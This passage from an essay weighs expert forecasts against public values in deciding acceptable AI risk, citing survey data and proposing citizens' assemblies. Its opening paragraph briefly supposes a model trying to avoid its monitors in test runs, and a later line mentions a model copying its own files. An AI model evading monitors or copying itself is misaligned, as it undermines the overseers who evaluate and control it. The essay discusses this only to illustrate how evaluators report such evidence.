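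An evaluator at an AI company faces the same choice when reading records of a model's behavior. Suppose that in 1,000 test runs the model clearly tried to avoid its monitors in four, and in another 30 it did something that could have been either evasion or a mistake. The evaluator could report a rate of 0.4 percent or 3.4 percent. Both figures are honest, but reporting only one gives readers a value judgment along with the facts. Evaluators can largely solve this by publishing both figures and their rule for borderline cases.

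Jeffrey's proposal is still a good ideal. A forecaster who says "2.1 percent" leaves the public much freer to decide for itself than an official who says "safe". Inductive risk is a reason for experts to state their thresholds openly, but it does not make their findings mere opinion. For example, how often the model copied its own files in a test does not depend on anyone's values.

### Who should decide what risk is acceptable?

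Experts and the public disagree about whether AI will do more good than harm. In the April and May 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. It found that 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public expected a positive impact.

| Over the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
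|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The gap could come from different expectations, different values or both. Experts and the public differ by 24 points on whether AI will help people solve problems, which is mostly a question of fact. But about two thirds of each group expect relationships to suffer. Someone who cares more about friendship than productivity could accept all of the experts' forecasts and still call the overall impact negative. Most forecasters in a later LEAP survey also expected life satisfaction to stay about the same even if AI makes people healthier and richer. Many optimists about AI in AI Impacts' survey also feared a disaster.

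Other surveys have found similar unease. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts and the American public have different expectations of AI over the next 20 years. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that people in the United States and Britain were more concerned than optimistic overall, but warned that few surveys track opinion over time.

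The best argument for letting citizens decide how much risk to accept is that they would bear it, and that nobody has special expertise in what they should value. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) thinks the legitimacy of measures such as long school closures during COVID-19 probably depends on whether the public has some chance to debate or resist them. The same could be true of AI rules. Researchers may be able to say how much a 90-day wait between models would reduce the danger, but whether that reduction is worth delaying a cure for a disease depends on what people value.

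Experts can also hide a choice of values inside technical advice. In *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, Reiner Grundmann (a different scholar from the defender of pre-emption) distinguishes specialists, who apply known rules to familiar problems, from advisers, who recommend what to do when values conflict. People let pilots fly aircraft without a vote because flying is specialist work, but deciding whether to build superintelligence is not. Grundmann warns that whoever chooses the members of an advisory committee can steer its conclusions, and he wants citizens to be able to challenge what experts have assumed or left out.

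There are serious arguments against letting the public decide. Citizens who misjudge the facts may choose a policy that defeats their own aims. The median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, about half the superforecasters' figure. If the superforecasters are right, a vote based on that belief could lead to less protection than the voters would want. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree. A majority can also accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, including children and the citizens of other countries.

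Watson's argument counts against letting a vote settle how likely a catastrophe is, but much less against letting citizens decide how large a chance they would tolerate and what they would give up to reduce it. Governments could ask experts and forecasters for a range of probabilities and ask citizens to set the threshold. Estimating the risk and setting the threshold overlap, as Douglas's rat liver example shows, so citizens would still need to question how the experts reached their range.

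### Citizens' assemblies on AI

An ordinary opinion poll is a poor way to set such a threshold, because most respondents have had little time to think about it. A citizens' assembly gives its members that time. The organisers choose residents by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population, pay them to attend for several weekends, and let them question experts from each side before they make recommendations. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA in 1976 worked in much the same way, although a city manager picked them.

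An assembly on AI would probably do better with a narrow question than with "Is AI dangerous?", which Hinton and LeCun cannot settle. Members could be asked how much delay they would accept to halve a risk that one group of forecasters puts at 2 percent and another at 12. If they supported a delay even at 2 percent, the government would not need to know which forecasters were right, but if they supported it only at 12, its policy would depend on the dispute.

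The organisers would have a lot of influence, since they would choose the witnesses and write the question. They could reduce that influence by letting the alarmed and the sceptical experts each pick half of the witnesses and approve the wording, and by publishing everything the members heard. Company secrets are harder to deal with. If the strongest evidence concerns unreleased models, the members would have to rely on evaluators who have seen it, or a law would have to give a few members access.

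An assembly in one country also cannot consent for everyone else. An American assembly might accept a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in return for faster growth, but Kenyans would face the same risk and get less of the growth. Governments could hold assemblies in several countries and put the same question to each. If the answers differed widely, the countries building the most powerful systems would have a reason to negotiate with the others before relying on their own citizens' consent.
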